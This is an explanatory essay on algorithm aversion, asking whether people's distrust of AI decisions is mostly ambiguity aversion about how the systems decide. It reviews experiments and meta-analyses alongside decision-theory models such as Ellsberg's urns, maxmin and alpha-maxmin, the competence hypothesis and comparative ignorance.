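# Is distrust of AI decisions mostly ambiguity aversion about their process?

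## Algorithm aversion, ambiguity aversion and two things people may not know about an AI

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject or discount an algorithm's decision or advice when the same thing from a human would have been acceptable. "Algorithm" here includes anything from a formula that weighs eight facts about a student to a large language model. The pattern matters because formulas often predict better than people do, so rejecting them can mean relying on worse predictions. In a meta-analysis of 136 studies of human health and behaviour by William Grove and colleagues (2000), algorithms were about 10% more accurate than human forecasters on average.

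Ambiguity aversion is one proposed explanation for distrust of AI decisions. People dislike bets whose odds they do not know, and they do not know how an AI decides. If this explains most of the distrust, then the distrust is an instance of something economists have studied since 1961, and it should shrink once people learn the right facts about the system. Rival explanations are that people distrust AI because of what they believe about machine errors, or because they object to machines deciding at all. If one of those is right, making the process transparent might change little. Any of these explanations must also account for the many cases in which people do not distrust algorithms.

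### Betting against a better forecaster

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports the best-known demonstration. Participants played admissions officers for an MBA programme. Each saw eight facts about a real past applicant, such as test score, interview quality and work experience, and forecast that student's eventual percentile rank among classmates. A statistical model made the same forecast from the same facts. Participants then chose in advance whether to use only their own forecasts or only the model's for ten further applicants, earning $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth.

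In the first study, with 361 participants, betting on the model would have earned the average participant $1.78, against $1.38 for betting on their own forecasts. Before choosing, about a quarter of the participants made 15 practice forecasts and saw their own results next to the model's. Another quarter saw only the model's results, another quarter saw only their own, and the rest saw neither. People who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it, even when they had just seen it forecast better than they did. Across five studies, 610 of the 741 people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better.

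Two of the studies used a different task, ranking US states by number of departing airline passengers, where the human forecasts contained 90 to 97% more error than the model's. The drop appeared there too, although in the smaller study it was not statistically significant among people who had seen the model outperform the human forecasts. In another study participants chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's, and those who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, so attachment to one's own judgement cannot be the whole explanation.

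Dietvorst and colleagues attribute the result to people losing confidence faster in a machine than in a human after a mistake. Their confidence ratings only partly fit this explanation. In the first study, average confidence in the model on a five-point scale was 3.04 among people who had seen no results and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's results. But most people who reported equal confidence in the model and the human still bet on the human. Something other than expected accuracy seems to have influenced their choice, unless the rating scale was too coarse to capture what they believed.

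### The opposite result

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, ran six experiments and found people leaning the other way. Their title names the pattern: algorithm appreciation means giving more weight to advice because it comes from an algorithm. They measured it with weight on advice, the share of the distance from a first estimate to the advice that a person moves when revising:

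weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means the person adopted it.

In the first experiment, 202 people guessed someone's weight from a photograph. All then received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off the truth. Some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from earlier participants. The average weight on advice was 0.45 with the algorithm label and 0.30 with the human one. A person who first guessed 183 pounds would therefore revise to 174 with the algorithm label and to 177 with the human one. The gap was similar when people forecast the chart positions of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and when they predicted how attractive and funny one stranger would find another (0.38 against 0.26). Before publishing, the researchers showed the matchmaking task to 119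 academics, many recruited through the mailing list of a society for research on judgement and decision-making, who on average predicted algorithm aversion.

None of these participants could see how the algorithm worked; they had only a one-line description and a number. This counts against the simplest version of the ambiguity explanation, in which not knowing how a system decides is enough to put people off. But the stakes were low, and the algorithm was compared with an ordinary participant or an average of several.

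Each person in these experiments saw only one adviser. Somebody who reads "an algorithm estimated 163 pounds" with no human to compare it with might not consider what an algorithm lacks. So Logg and colleagues gave some participants both options and asked whose advice they wanted. Of 52 people, 39 (75%) picked the algorithm. Among those who saw only one adviser, the usual gap appeared, 0.50 against 0.35.

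Appreciation of algorithms weakened when people could rely on their own judgment instead, and when they were experts. Using the airline task from the earlier studies, the researchers asked people to stake their bonus on an algorithm or on a human. 88% chose the algorithm over another participant, but only 66% chose it over themselves. In a separate comparison, 70 US national security professionals and 301 lay people made forecasts about geopolitics and business and also guessed a weight. The lay people relied more on advice from the algorithm than on advice from a human, while the professionals relied little on either and were less accurate than the lay people when the advice came from an algorithm. This hardly looks like algorithm aversion, since the professionals discounted human advice too.

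The two sets of experiments conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Logg and colleagues point out that participants in the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues either preferred the model or were indifferent before they saw any results. Those participants turned against the model after receiving feedback, which the appreciation experiments did not give.

### How large the effects are, and when they appear

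Several research teams have since pooled the literature. They report results as Cohen's d, which is the average response to the AI minus the average response to the human, divided by the standard deviation of responses. A negative d means aversion to the AI.

*From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) combined 287 effect sizes from 136 studies with about 119,000 participants and found an average effect of −0.15, meaning that people responded less favourably to AI than to humans. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 effect sizes and found an average of −0.21. *A meta-analysis of the effects of AI agent implementation on customer-level outcomes* (Srinivasa Raja, Orazi and colleagues, 2026) also found that customers respond less favourably to AI on average. These effects are small. If responses follow a bell curve, a d of −0.15 means that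 a random response to a human is more favourable than a random response to an AI about 54 times in 100.

The average combines preferences in opposite directions. Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, split 442 effect sizes by two conditions. People preferred the AI (d = 0.27) when they saw it as more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment, and preferred the human (d = −0.50) when either condition was not met. Forecasting stock prices is a typical case of AI appreciation, according to the National Law Review's *Why Our Minds Sometimes Say No*.

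The full output behind the paper by Zehnle and colleagues, posted online under the heading *Descriptive Statistics*, breaks the average down further:

| Condition | Number of effect sizes | Average d |
|---|---|---|
| The human alternative is an expert | 355 | −0.27 |
| The human alternative is not an expert | 83 | 0.01 |
| The AI has extensive autonomy | 351 | −0.28 |
| The AI has limited autonomy | 86 | −0.05 |
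| The AI performs worse than the human | 28 | −0.53 |
| The AI performs as well as the human | 102 | −0.23 |
| The AI performs better than the human | 35 | −0.11 |
| Studies from 2015 to 2019 | 97 | −0.42 |
| Studies from 2020 onwards | 300 | −0.12 |

The early papers probably disagree in good part because some compared algorithms with human experts and others compared them with non-experts. People who choose a doctor over a machine may simply think doctors are good. When the alternative is another layperson, the average aversion is zero, and the human advisers in *Algorithm appreciation* were mostly laypeople.

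Autonomy is a factor in both datasets. Li and colleagues estimate that, holding other features constant, acceptance is 0.34 lower when an AI acts than when it only advises. It is 0.48 higher when people see the AI as more capable than a human at the task, about 0.20 lower for tasks that involve moral judgement and 0.23 lower for tasks that involve sensitive personal data. These estimates all compare different studies. A study of AI judges differs from a study of song forecasts in many ways besides morality, and no regression will control for all of them.

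Aversion also seems to be shrinking. The newest studies in the Zehnle and colleagues dataset date from 2023, so the average of −0.12 for recent work predates the systems people use in 2026. For studies from 2020 onwards, *Descriptive Statistics* gives an average of 0.02 for what people think of the AI's performance or competence, −0.17 for how they feel about it and −0.19 for what they do. People rate the machine about as highly as the human but still use it somewhat less. The three averages come from partly different studies, but the pattern resembles that of the 2015 participants who had equal confidence in both forecasters and bet on the human.

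*Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments from 2020 to 2026, finds that people underuse good systems and also rely too heavily on deficient ones. An explanation that predicts wariness of every opaque system would therefore predict too much distrust.

### Choosing, discounting and overriding

Part of the confusion comes from measuring different behaviours and calling all of them aversion.

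Participants in the MBA study chose a human over a machine. They had to choose one or the other for all ten rounds, before seeing any of the forecasts they were betting on. This magnifies small leanings, because someone who slightly prefers the human picks the human for every round.

People also discount advice from other humans, so their use of an algorithm's advice should be compared with that baseline. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, found that people move 32% of the way towards advice when the description of the adviser suggests low quality, 37% when it is neutral and 48% when it suggests high quality. So people who move 35% of the way towards an algorithm's advice may just be applying the ordinary discount. People can also give an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's and still underuse it. In a further experiment,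 Logg and colleagues told participants that an algorithm had combined the estimates of 314 people. Participants moved 34% of the way towards the algorithm's advice and 24% of the way towards advice from one random person, although the best policy would have been to adopt the algorithm's figure outright.

Overriding means setting aside a particular output after receiving it. A radiologist who dismisses a flag on a scan has seen the scan, and may be right to dismiss it. We can therefore learn little from the number of overrides until we know how many of the overridden outputs were wrong. Irlenbusch places overriding and delegation under accountability (who answers for the result), and advice-taking under transparency. The option to override can also affect whether people choose to use an algorithm. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), a follow-up by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, found that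 people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts.

Results can depend on which behaviour researchers measure. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis in which people preferred human advice when they had to decide whether to follow it, but rated human and AI content equally when they only had to judge it. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, likewise found no aversion when participants evaluated answers to economic questions. Li and colleagues' results are less clear. Their averages for attitudes (−0.12) and behaviour (−0.17) are statistically indistinguishable, and a gap appears only after they control for other features of the studies. Reluctance also does not always change the decision. *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision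 support* reports an experiment in which people took longer to accept algorithmic advice than human advice but agreed with it just as often.

Ambiguity aversion describes which of two bets a person prefers, so it applies most directly to choices between options. Using it to explain why people discount or override a machine's estimate requires extra assumptions about how they combine that estimate with their own beliefs.

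### Ellsberg's two urns

The idea goes back to the economist Daniel Ellsberg. His paper *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) describes two urns, each holding 100 balls that are either red or black. One urn holds exactly 50 of each, but you aren't told the proportion in the other. You name a colour, choose an urn and draw one ball from it. You win $100 if the ball matches the colour you named.

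Most people do not mind whether they bet on red or black, but with either colour they would rather draw from the 50–50 urn than from the unknown one.

No single belief about the unknown urn can justify both preferences. Let p be the probability a person gives to drawing red from it. Preferring the 50–50 urn for a bet on red implies that p is less than 0.5. Preferring the 50–50 urn for a bet on black implies that 1 − p is less than 0.5, so p is more than 0.5. The person therefore avoids the unknown urn because they mind not knowing the odds, not because they believe it contains fewer winning balls. Ellsberg tried the question informally on colleagues and audiences, and many later experiments with real money found the same pattern.

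*Risk* is uncertainty in which a person knows the probabilities, as with the 50–50 urn. *Ambiguity* is uncertainty in which the person doesn't know them or knows only their range. *Ambiguity aversion* is a preference for a bet with known odds over a comparable bet with unknown odds. It differs from risk aversion, which makes someone take a sure $50 over an even chance of $100.

Ambiguity aversion depends a good deal on comparison. In *Ambiguity Aversion and Comparative Ignorance*, Craig Fox and Amos Tversky (1995) found that people put a lower price on the ambiguous bet when they saw both bets, but that the difference nearly vanished when separate groups priced one bet each. It may therefore matter whether people judge the human and the algorithm together or separately. The test by Logg and colleagues showed no reversal. But across the literature, *Descriptive Statistics* puts average aversion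 at −0.38 when the same participants responded to both human and AI, and at −0.19 when different participants responded to each. Ambiguity aversion could explain part of this difference, but so could anything else people dislike about machines, if a side-by-side comparison drew attention to it.

### Unknown process and unknown accuracy

Relying on an AI system is like betting on a draw from an urn. The person wins if the system is right, so the odds are the system's accuracy. The bet is ambiguous if the system has *unknown accuracy*, meaning that the person does not know how often it is right. Suppose an admissions officer knows that a colleague judges 7 in 10 applicants correctly, but knows only that a model judges between 5 and 9 in 10 correctly. Relying on the colleague is like betting on the 50–50 urn because the odds are known, while relying on the model is like betting on the other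 urn.

Some participants in the MBA study were in roughly this position, having seen 15 of their own results and none of the model's. If a dislike of unknown odds had dominated, they should have been the most eager to avoid the model. But the participants who had not seen the model perform, including this group, bet on it *more* often than those who had seen both records. This does not rule out ambiguity aversion, because seeing the model's record narrows the range of plausible accuracies but can also reveal that its accuracy is lower than people had hoped. In the larger airline study, participants who had seen no results expected the model to place 30 of the 50 states exactly right, and it placed only 6 correctly. Disappointment on that scale could easily outweigh any comfort from having firmer odds.

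People usually complain about a different problem with AI, an *unknown process*, meaning that they do not know how the system reaches its decisions. The two problems are easy to confuse because users of a typical AI product face both, but either can occur alone.

A university might decide to admit every applicant with a grade average above 3.5 and at least two years of work experience. Anyone can apply this rule by hand, and rejected applicants can see which requirement they missed. But if the rule is new and nobody has checked it against the results of past students, people know exactly how it works without knowing how accurate it is. It might pick out good students 80% of the time or do no better than chance.

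With weather forecasting, by contrast, hardly anyone who relies on a forecast could describe the model that produced it, but the model's accuracy is on record. Logg and colleagues suggest that people are comfortable with such models because they have been widely used for decades. Over that time, forecasters have also been able to check how often it rains when a model gives a 70% chance.

A person who is ambiguity averse in Ellsberg's sense, and who knows that record, should be more at ease with the weather model than with the admissions rule, while a person who wants to see how a decision is made should prefer the admissions rule. Ambiguity about the process can therefore explain distrust of AI only if not knowing the process makes people less sure of the odds. This could plausibly happen when people doubt that a system's overall record applies to them. A hiring system may have a public record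 of being right about 90% of past candidates, but a candidate with an unusual career can reasonably wonder whether it is that accurate for her, and she has little basis for judging this if she doesn't know what the system looks at.

An experiment could separate the two by varying what people know about the process while holding fixed what they know about the accuracy, and then doing the reverse. The pooled literature has little data for this. Only 7 of the 287 effect sizes that Li and colleagues collected come from systems whose workings users could see. In *Descriptive Statistics*, 13 of 440 come with an explanation of the AI, and 275 have no entry for how the AI's performance compared with the human's.

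## How ambiguity aversion would lead someone to reject a better AI

Suppose you can get a forecast from a human expert or from an AI. You know that the expert is right 75% of the time, but you know only that the AI is right somewhere between 65% and 95% of the time. The middle of that range is 80%, so your best guess is that the AI is better. You might still choose the expert because you dislike not knowing the odds. Your choice depends on how wide the range is and how much you dislike the uncertainty. Decision theorists have rules for calculating when someone with this dislike would reject the AI and when they would accept it, so experiments can prove the explanation wrong.

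### Judging a bet by its worst case

In the standard theory of choice, a person attaches one probability to each possible outcome and picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the outcomes weighted by those probabilities. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, replaced the single probability with a set. Someone with too little information to settle on one probability considers every probability in the set, works out the expected utility of an option under each, and judges the option by the lowest. If C is the set of probability distributions the person considers possible and u is their utility, the value of an option f is

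V(f) = minimum, over all P in C, of the expected value of u(f) under P

The person then picks the option with the highest V. They maximise the minimum, which is why the rule is called *maxmin*.

This removes the contradiction in Ellsberg's urns. Suppose a person thinks the unknown urn could hold anywhere from 40 to 60 red balls out of 100, with the rest black. The worst case is 40 red balls for a bet on red and 60 for a bet on black. The person therefore treats each bet as a 40% chance of winning and prefers the known urn, which offers 50%. Because each bet has its own worst case, the person doesn't need to believe that both colours are in the minority.

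In a theorem published in 1989, Gilboa and Schmeidler also worked out which patterns of choice the rule amounts to. Two of their conditions depart from the standard theory. Under the first, uncertainty aversion, a person who finds two bets equally good must find tossing a coin to decide between them at least as good as either. With the unknown urn, letting a coin pick the colour gives a 50% chance of winning whatever the urn contains, so somebody who dislikes unknown odds should welcome the coin. The second condition weakens a standard axiom, requiring only that mixing two options with the same sure outcome never reverses a preference between them. Anyone who meets these two conditions and a few routine ones, such as transitivity, chooses as if they had a set of probabilities and judged each option by the worst one for it. The theorem covers only choices, so a person could meet its conditions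 without ever picturing a worst case.

If a correct forecast counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the AI is worth 0.65 under maxmin and the expert 0.75, so the person picks the expert. They would still pick the expert if the AI's range ran from 74% to 99%, which seems more cautious than most people are.

A milder rule, *alpha-maxmin*, also gives some weight to the best case. Henkel (2022), in *Experimental Evidence on the Relationship between Perceived Ambiguity and Likelihood Insensitivity*, uses it to separate how much ambiguity people see from how much they dislike it. The weight on the worst case is α, a number between 0 and 1, and the best case gets the rest. For the AI this gives

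value of the AI = 0.65α + 0.95(1 − α) = 0.95 − 0.30α

At α = 1 this is maxmin again, and at α = 0.5 the person uses the midpoint of 80%. The AI and the expert tie when 0.95 − 0.30α = 0.75, so α = 2/3, and anyone with a higher α picks the expert. Someone with α = 0.8, for instance, values the AI at 0.71. If the AI's true accuracy is 80%, that person gives up 5 correct forecasts in every 100 by choosing the expert.

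The cutoff moves with the width of the range, even when the midpoint stays at 80%:

| What the person knows about the AI's accuracy | Value of the AI | Who picks the 75% expert |
|---|---|---|
| 60% to 100% | 1.00 − 0.40α | people with α above 0.625 |
| 65% to 95% | 0.95 − 0.30α | people with α above 0.667 |
| 70% to 90% | 0.90 − 0.20α | people with α above 0.75 |
| 75% to 85% | 0.85 − 0.10α | nobody (a tie at α = 1) |
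| exactly 80% | 0.80 | nobody |

How the AI works appears nowhere in this calculation.

### Measuring the attitude

To test this, researchers need to measure how people feel about unknown odds. They usually use the *matching probability*, the known probability of winning a prize that a person finds exactly as good as winning the same prize if a given uncertain event happens. In *The Distribution of Ambiguity Attitudes*, von Gaudecker, Wogrolly and Zimpelmann (2022) measured it for about 2,200 Dutch people over three years. In one question, respondents chose between a bet that paid €20 if a €1,000 investment in the Amsterdam stock index was worth more than €1,100 six months later and a wheel of fortune that paid €20 with a 50% chance. The wheel's odds went up in the next question if they had picked the stock bet and down if they had picked the wheel. Three or four such choices narrow the matching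 probability to a small interval.

A matching probability of 30% is hard to interpret by itself, because the person may dislike unknown odds or may just think the event is unlikely. Experiments with urns can avoid this problem, since nobody has a reason to expect red more than black. But people may have reasons to expect one stock price, or one level of AI accuracy, more than another.

Baillon, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring Ambiguity Attitudes for All (Natural) Events*, found a way to cancel out people's beliefs using three events, exactly one of which will happen. Henkel used changes in temperature from one day to the next: a fall of more than 1.8 degrees, a rise of more than 1.8 degrees, or something in between. Each participant gave a matching probability for each event and for each pair of events, such as "a fall or a rise of more than 1.8 degrees". Whatever people believe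 about the weather, their probabilities for the three single events must add up to 1, so they average 1/3. Each event belongs to two of the three pairs, so the pairs average 2/3. A person with no attitude to ambiguity will have average matching probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3, and any departure from these reflects attitude instead of belief.

Write ms for the average over single events and mc for the average over pairs. The two indices are

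b = 1 − mc − ms  (ambiguity aversion)

a = 3 × (1/3 − (mc − ms))  (insensitivity)

The index b is positive when a person's matching probabilities are too low overall, meaning they give up some chance of winning to avoid unknown odds, and negative when a person seeks ambiguity. The index a measures *ambiguity-generated insensitivity*, which is reacting too little to differences in likelihood when the odds are unknown. It is 0 when the person responds fully to the difference between a bet on one event and a bet on two, and 1 when they value both bets the same, as if everything were near fifty-fifty.

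Someone with ms = 0.35 and mc = 0.55 has b = 1 − 0.55 − 0.35 = 0.10 and a = 3 × (0.333 − 0.20) = 0.40, so they are mildly averse and rather insensitive. They value single events slightly above what their beliefs justify (0.35 against 0.33) and pairs of events well below (0.55 against 0.67).

The indices connect to alpha-maxmin if a person gives weight 1 − ε to a best guess p and weight ε to the possibility that the chance is anything from 0 to 1. Their range of probabilities then runs from (1 − ε)p to (1 − ε)p + ε, and, as Henkel sets out, a = ε and b = (2α − 1)ε. The person above therefore has ε = 0.40 and α = 0.625. If someone reliable told them that the AI's accuracy lay between 65% and 95%, they would value it at about 0.76. They would choose it over the expert because their α is below 2/3, even though they are ambiguity averse by the standard measure.

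### People who see everything as nearer to fifty-fifty

Usually nobody supplies the range, and people have to form their own. If our person's best guess for the AI is 80%, they will treat anything from 48% to 88% as possible, and with α = 0.625 they will value the AI at 0.63. Now they reject it. Rearranging the formulas gives the value of any ambiguous bet directly from the two indices:

value = (1 − a) × p + (a − b)/2

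This person values an ambiguous bet with a best-guess probability of p as much as a bet with a known probability of 0.6p + 0.15. They treat a best guess of 80% like a known 63% chance, but a best guess of 10% like a known 21% chance. They undervalue ambiguous bets when p is above 37.5% and overvalue them when it is below.

Insensitivity can produce the rejection even without aversion. Someone with a = 0.40 and b = 0 values an AI with a best-guess accuracy of 80% at 0.68, so they prefer the expert at 0.75. This person neither likes nor dislikes ambiguity on average, but they adjust an uncertain 80% towards 50% and don't adjust a known 75%. Researchers who measured only b would find nothing to explain this choice.

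Real choices largely fit this pattern: on average, the Dutch respondents were averse to ambiguity when the event was likely and sought it when the event was unlikely. Baillon and Bleichrodt (2015), in *Testing Ambiguity Models through the Measurement of Probabilities for Gains and Losses*, found the same for gains that depended on stock indices. For losses they found the reverse, with people avoiding ambiguity about unlikely losses and seeking it for likely ones. A reliable AI's correct answer is a likely gain and its mistake is an unlikely loss, so people should be wary either way. The wariness may be weaker where people think mainly about mistakes, because L'Haridon, Vieider and colleagues (2017), who studied almost 3,000 students in 30 countries, found aversion for gains everywhere but much less of it for losses.

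Insensitivity also appears to rise as people know less. Henkel asked 126 participants, nearly all students, about temperature changes four days and eight weeks ahead, and analysed the answers of 113. They gave a best guess for each event and then used a slider to show how precise they thought it was. The average width of their ranges rose from 0.27 at four days to 0.45 at eight weeks. Index a rose from 0.46 to 0.66, and it rose most for the people whose ranges widened most. Index b stayed near −0.13, so on average this group liked ambiguity slightly at both distances. Even so, if they treated an AI the way they treated weather eight weeks ahead, the average scores imply that they would value an AI with a best-guess accuracy of 80% as if its accuracy were known to be 67%, and would pick the 75% expert instead.

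Similarly, time pressure increased insensitivity but not aversion in the experiment by Baillon and colleagues. Someone who must decide quickly whether to follow an AI may therefore distinguish less between a good system and a mediocre one, without disliking unknown odds any more.

Suspicion could be mistaken for ambiguity aversion or insensitivity. Participants might avoid the unknown urn because they think the experimenter filled it to save money, much as customers might suspect that a company has hidden its AI's failures. Li, Fairley and Fenneman (2024), in *Does it matter how we produce ambiguity in experiments?*, compared unknown urns filled by the experimenter, by another participant, by a lottery and by random numbers from nature. They tested 233 students and found no significant differences in aversion or insensitivity between the methods. Each method had fewer than 60 students, so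 the study could have missed a small effect, but suspicion does not seem to be the main reason people avoid the urn.

### Betting on what you feel you understand

Bets on urns are unusual because nobody can be good at them. Heath and Tversky (1991), in *Preference and Belief*, asked whether people still avoid unknown odds when the bet depends on their own knowledge. They proposed the *competence hypothesis*, which holds that when two bets seem equally likely to win, people prefer the one in an area where they feel knowledgeable.

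In their first experiment, 55 students answered four-option questions on subjects such as history and sport and rated their confidence in each answer. They then chose between betting on their answer and betting on a lottery whose chance of winning equalled that confidence. A student who was 75% sure, for example, could bet on being right or on drawing one of 75 winning chips out of 100. Confidence in an answer is vaguer than a count of chips, so ambiguity aversion implies that people should always take the lottery. When their confidence was 50% or less, students who played for money mostly did, betting on their own answers only 29% of the time. At 75% confidence and above, they bet on their answers 55% of the time, and unpaid students did so 69% of the time. In a repeat of the experiment, participants who were 75% confident bet on their answers most of the time, even when the lottery offered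 a chance 6 percentage points higher.

People seem to prefer their own judgement on subjects they know well, even when they will probably lose. Heath and Tversky asked 108 students about long shots, such as which film would win the next Oscar for best picture. When students knew the subject well but thought their prediction was probably wrong, 61% of the time they still preferred it to a lottery with the same chance of winning. When they knew little about the subject, they preferred their prediction 36% of the time.

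Another experiment recruited 23 students who knew a lot about either politics or football and little about the other. On average they ranked a bet on their strong subject first, a lottery second and a bet on their weak subject third, though all three had the same stated chance of winning. Ambiguity aversion could explain why they preferred the lottery to their weak subject, but not why they preferred their strong subject to the lottery. Choosing their strong subject would also have made them less likely to win, because they were most overconfident where they felt expert. Those bets would have won 60% of the time and the lotteries 69%.

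All these comparisons rely on people's stated probabilities, so a final experiment avoided using them. Sixty-eight students priced bets that paid $15 if they won. Some bets concerned familiar facts, such as whether New York and San Francisco are more than 2,500 miles apart, and others unfamiliar ones, such as the distance between Beijing and Bangkok. Different students priced the opposite side of each bet. Exactly one side of each bet wins, so the fair prices of the two sides average $7.50. Students offered an average of $7.12 for familiar bets, $5.96 for unfamiliar ones and $7 for a coin toss.

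Heath and Tversky explain this through credit and blame. People who know a subject can take credit for being right and put a wrong answer down to an upset, while people who don't know it get little credit for a lucky guess and look ignorant when they're wrong. They argue that Ellsberg's unknown urn is unattractive for the same reason, since the mix of colours is a fact somebody could know and the bettor doesn't. In one of their examples, people could bet on whether a random share rose or fell yesterday, without being able to look it up, or on whether it will rise or fall tomorrow. The odds are equally vague for both bets, but yesterday's answer already exists, and 67% of 184 people preferred to bet on tomorrow.

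Something similar could be true of an AI whose developers know how it works when its users do not. Users would then find an unknown process unattractive even if it didn't make them doubt the AI's accuracy. The experiments didn't test this, though, because people bet on their own answers and not on someone else's. The hypothesis applies more directly when people choose between an AI's judgment and their own. If the hypothesis is right, people who feel expert should resist the AI most. The national security professionals who gave little weight to an algorithm's advice are consistent with this, although they discounted human advice as well.

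Competence doesn't fully replace ambiguity aversion. Moore and colleagues (2010) separated the two in three experiments and found that each had its own effect. Participants preferred a chance bet with clear odds to a bet on their own ability when the ability bet was ambiguous because of chance rather than uncertainty about how good they were.

### Seeing both options at once

Fox and Tversky proposed the *comparative ignorance* hypothesis to explain why ambiguous bets lose value mainly beside clearer ones. Under this hypothesis, the contrast makes the less familiar bet less attractive, or the more familiar one more attractive. Arlo-Costa and Helzner (2005), in *Comparative Ignorance and the Ellsberg Phenomenon*, describe one of the experiments from 1995, in which 141 Stanford undergraduates made offers for tickets that paid $100 for drawing a poker chip of a particular colour. One bag held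 50 red and 50 black chips, and the other held 100 in an unknown mix. Students who saw only one bag offered similar amounts, $17.94 for the known mix and $18.42 for the unknown one. Students who saw both offered $24.34 for the known mix and $14.85 for the unknown one.

About two thirds of the gap comes from the known bag becoming more attractive, and one third from the unknown bag becoming less attractive. By analogy, people could reject an AI presented next to a human expert partly because the comparison makes the expert look better.

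The claim that aversion disappears without a comparison has not held up well. Arlo-Costa and Helzner ran a similar test with 97 students at Carnegie Mellon and a $55 prize. In one pair of groups, students asked first about the known bag offered $15.33 on average, and students asked first about the unknown bag offered $5.42. In a second pair, the averages were $13.65 and $6.40. None of these students had yet seen the other bag. Chow and Sarin, in *Comparative Ignorance and the Ellsberg Paradox* (2001), found that the price difference was larger when people judged the bets together but remained when they judged them apart. Some students may have imagined the clearer bag for themselves, but if imagined comparisons count, the claim is hard to refute. It is safer to expect aversion to shrink, rather than vanish, when people see one option at a time.

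### Five predictions

If ambiguity aversion explains most distrust of AI, five things should follow.

1. **Stating the AI's accuracy precisely should remove the distrust.** Once people believe that the AI is right exactly 80% of the time, it is worth 0.80 to everyone, whatever their α, and nobody should prefer the 75% expert. People who still do must have another reason. A fair test has to keep the best guess constant, for example by telling one group "80%" and another "between 65% and 95%". If people had assumed that the AI was right about 60% of the time, learning that the figure is 80% would win them over simply because it is good news. People must also believe that the figure applies to their own case.

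2. **People who are more averse to ambiguity should distrust AI more.** This presumes that aversion is a fairly stable trait, so that a person's bets on urns or shares reveal something about how they would treat an AI. Von Gaudecker and colleagues give some support for this. In their data, aversion was stable over the three years and carried over from the stock market to climate change, while insensitivity carried over less well. They also sorted people into four types of similar size. One came close to the standard theory, one was insensitive and averse, one was insensitive and slightly ambiguity seeking, and one chose too erratically to classify. So only about a quarter of people were clearly averse. Since the average preference for humans over AI is small, a minority that size might be enough to produce it. A study should measure insensitivity as well, because it can make people reject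 a good AI even when b is zero.

3. **The human must seem less ambiguous than the AI.** Suppose you know only that the expert is right between 65% and 85% of the time. The expert is then worth 0.85 − 0.20α, and the AI beats that for every α below 1. Few patients know how often their doctor is right, so the explanation needs them to *feel* that they have a better idea of the doctor's accuracy than of the machine's. An adviser's manner might create that feeling. Baillon, Cabantous and Wakker (2012), in *Aggregating Imprecise or Conflicting Beliefs*, gave people probability judgements from two advisers and found that when the advisers disagreed, one who expressed certainty received extra weight. A confident doctor could seem less ambiguous without being more accurate, and so could a confident chatbot.

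4. **Distrust should shrink when people judge the human and the AI separately, and reverse when success is unlikely.** The reversal is the more telling half, because a general dislike of machines would not produce it. Imagine a chemist who knows that 10% of the compounds a colleague suggests pass a first test, and whose best guess for an AI is also 10% but much less certain. With a = 0.40 and b = 0.10, the chemist would value the AI's suggestions like a known 21% and should prefer them. Strict maxmin does not predict this reversal, since a person who looks only at the worst case avoids ambiguity at any odds.

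5. **Revealing how the AI works should help only as far as it narrows people's beliefs about its accuracy.** A hospital might learn that a diagnostic system was trained on patients much like its own and narrow its range from 65–95% to 75–85%. Nobody there should then prefer the 75% expert. A description of the system's software that leaves the range at 65–95% should change nothing, and people with α above 2/3 should go on choosing the expert. If the hospital learns instead that the training patients were quite different from its own, the range may widen or move down, and transparency will reduce reliance. The competence hypothesis differs here. It allows an explanation to increase reliance just by making people feel that they understand the system, even if they have learned nothing about how often it is right.

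## The case that people distrust AI because they do not know how it decides

Few patients know how often either a doctor or an algorithm is right. Ambiguity aversion can therefore explain why they prefer the doctor only if the doctor's odds of being right feel clearer to them. The most plausible reason they would is that people think they know how doctors decide.

The argument is strongest when it concerns a single case, as with the job candidate who has an unusual career. A patient who believes that dermatologists look for moles with ragged edges can tell herself that her ragged mole is easy to diagnose. She can't do this with an algorithm if she doesn't know which features it uses, so she remains unsure of her odds even if she knows its overall accuracy. She can distrust it for this reason without believing that it makes more mistakes than the doctor or that machines shouldn't make diagnoses.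 Learning which features the algorithm uses should therefore make her distrust it less.

Some survey evidence suggests that people distrust AI because they do not know how it decides. In *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, Rossi, Shamnath and colleagues (2026) asked 1,185 US adults about medical recommendations, such as having a lung biopsy. Participants first read that risk calculators, which turn facts such as age and smoking into a number, are easy to explain because the maths is simple, and that AI cannot always explain its rules. The odds of trusting rather than distrusting a recommendation were 41% lower when the doctor used AI than when the doctor used a calculator. For example, if 80 in every 100 people with an opinion trusted the doctor with the calculator, about 70 would trust the doctor with the AI. Stated willingness to follow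 the advice differed less, by the equivalent of a fall from 80 to 77 in every 100.

The two tools differ in more than how easy they are to explain, so opacity may not be the cause. Opacity also doesn't easily explain why people were most likely to trust a doctor who used no tool, since that doctor has no formula for anyone to inspect.

### Human minds are opaque too

A judge can give reasons for a sentence, but nobody, including the judge, can check that those reasons produced it. *AI in Cardiac Imaging* describes the human brain as a black box, meaning that its workings are hidden, and suggests that people forget this because they can easily explain their own decisions afterwards. If a hidden process were enough to make people wary of AI, they would also be wary of judges and doctors.

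The same paper points out that a patient can at least question a doctor. This could matter a lot even if doctors describe their own reasoning badly, because the patient can ask whether the doctor considered a particular symptom. But in most experiments on this topic, people only read about a decision-maker and cannot ask it questions, and they still treat a human differently from an AI.

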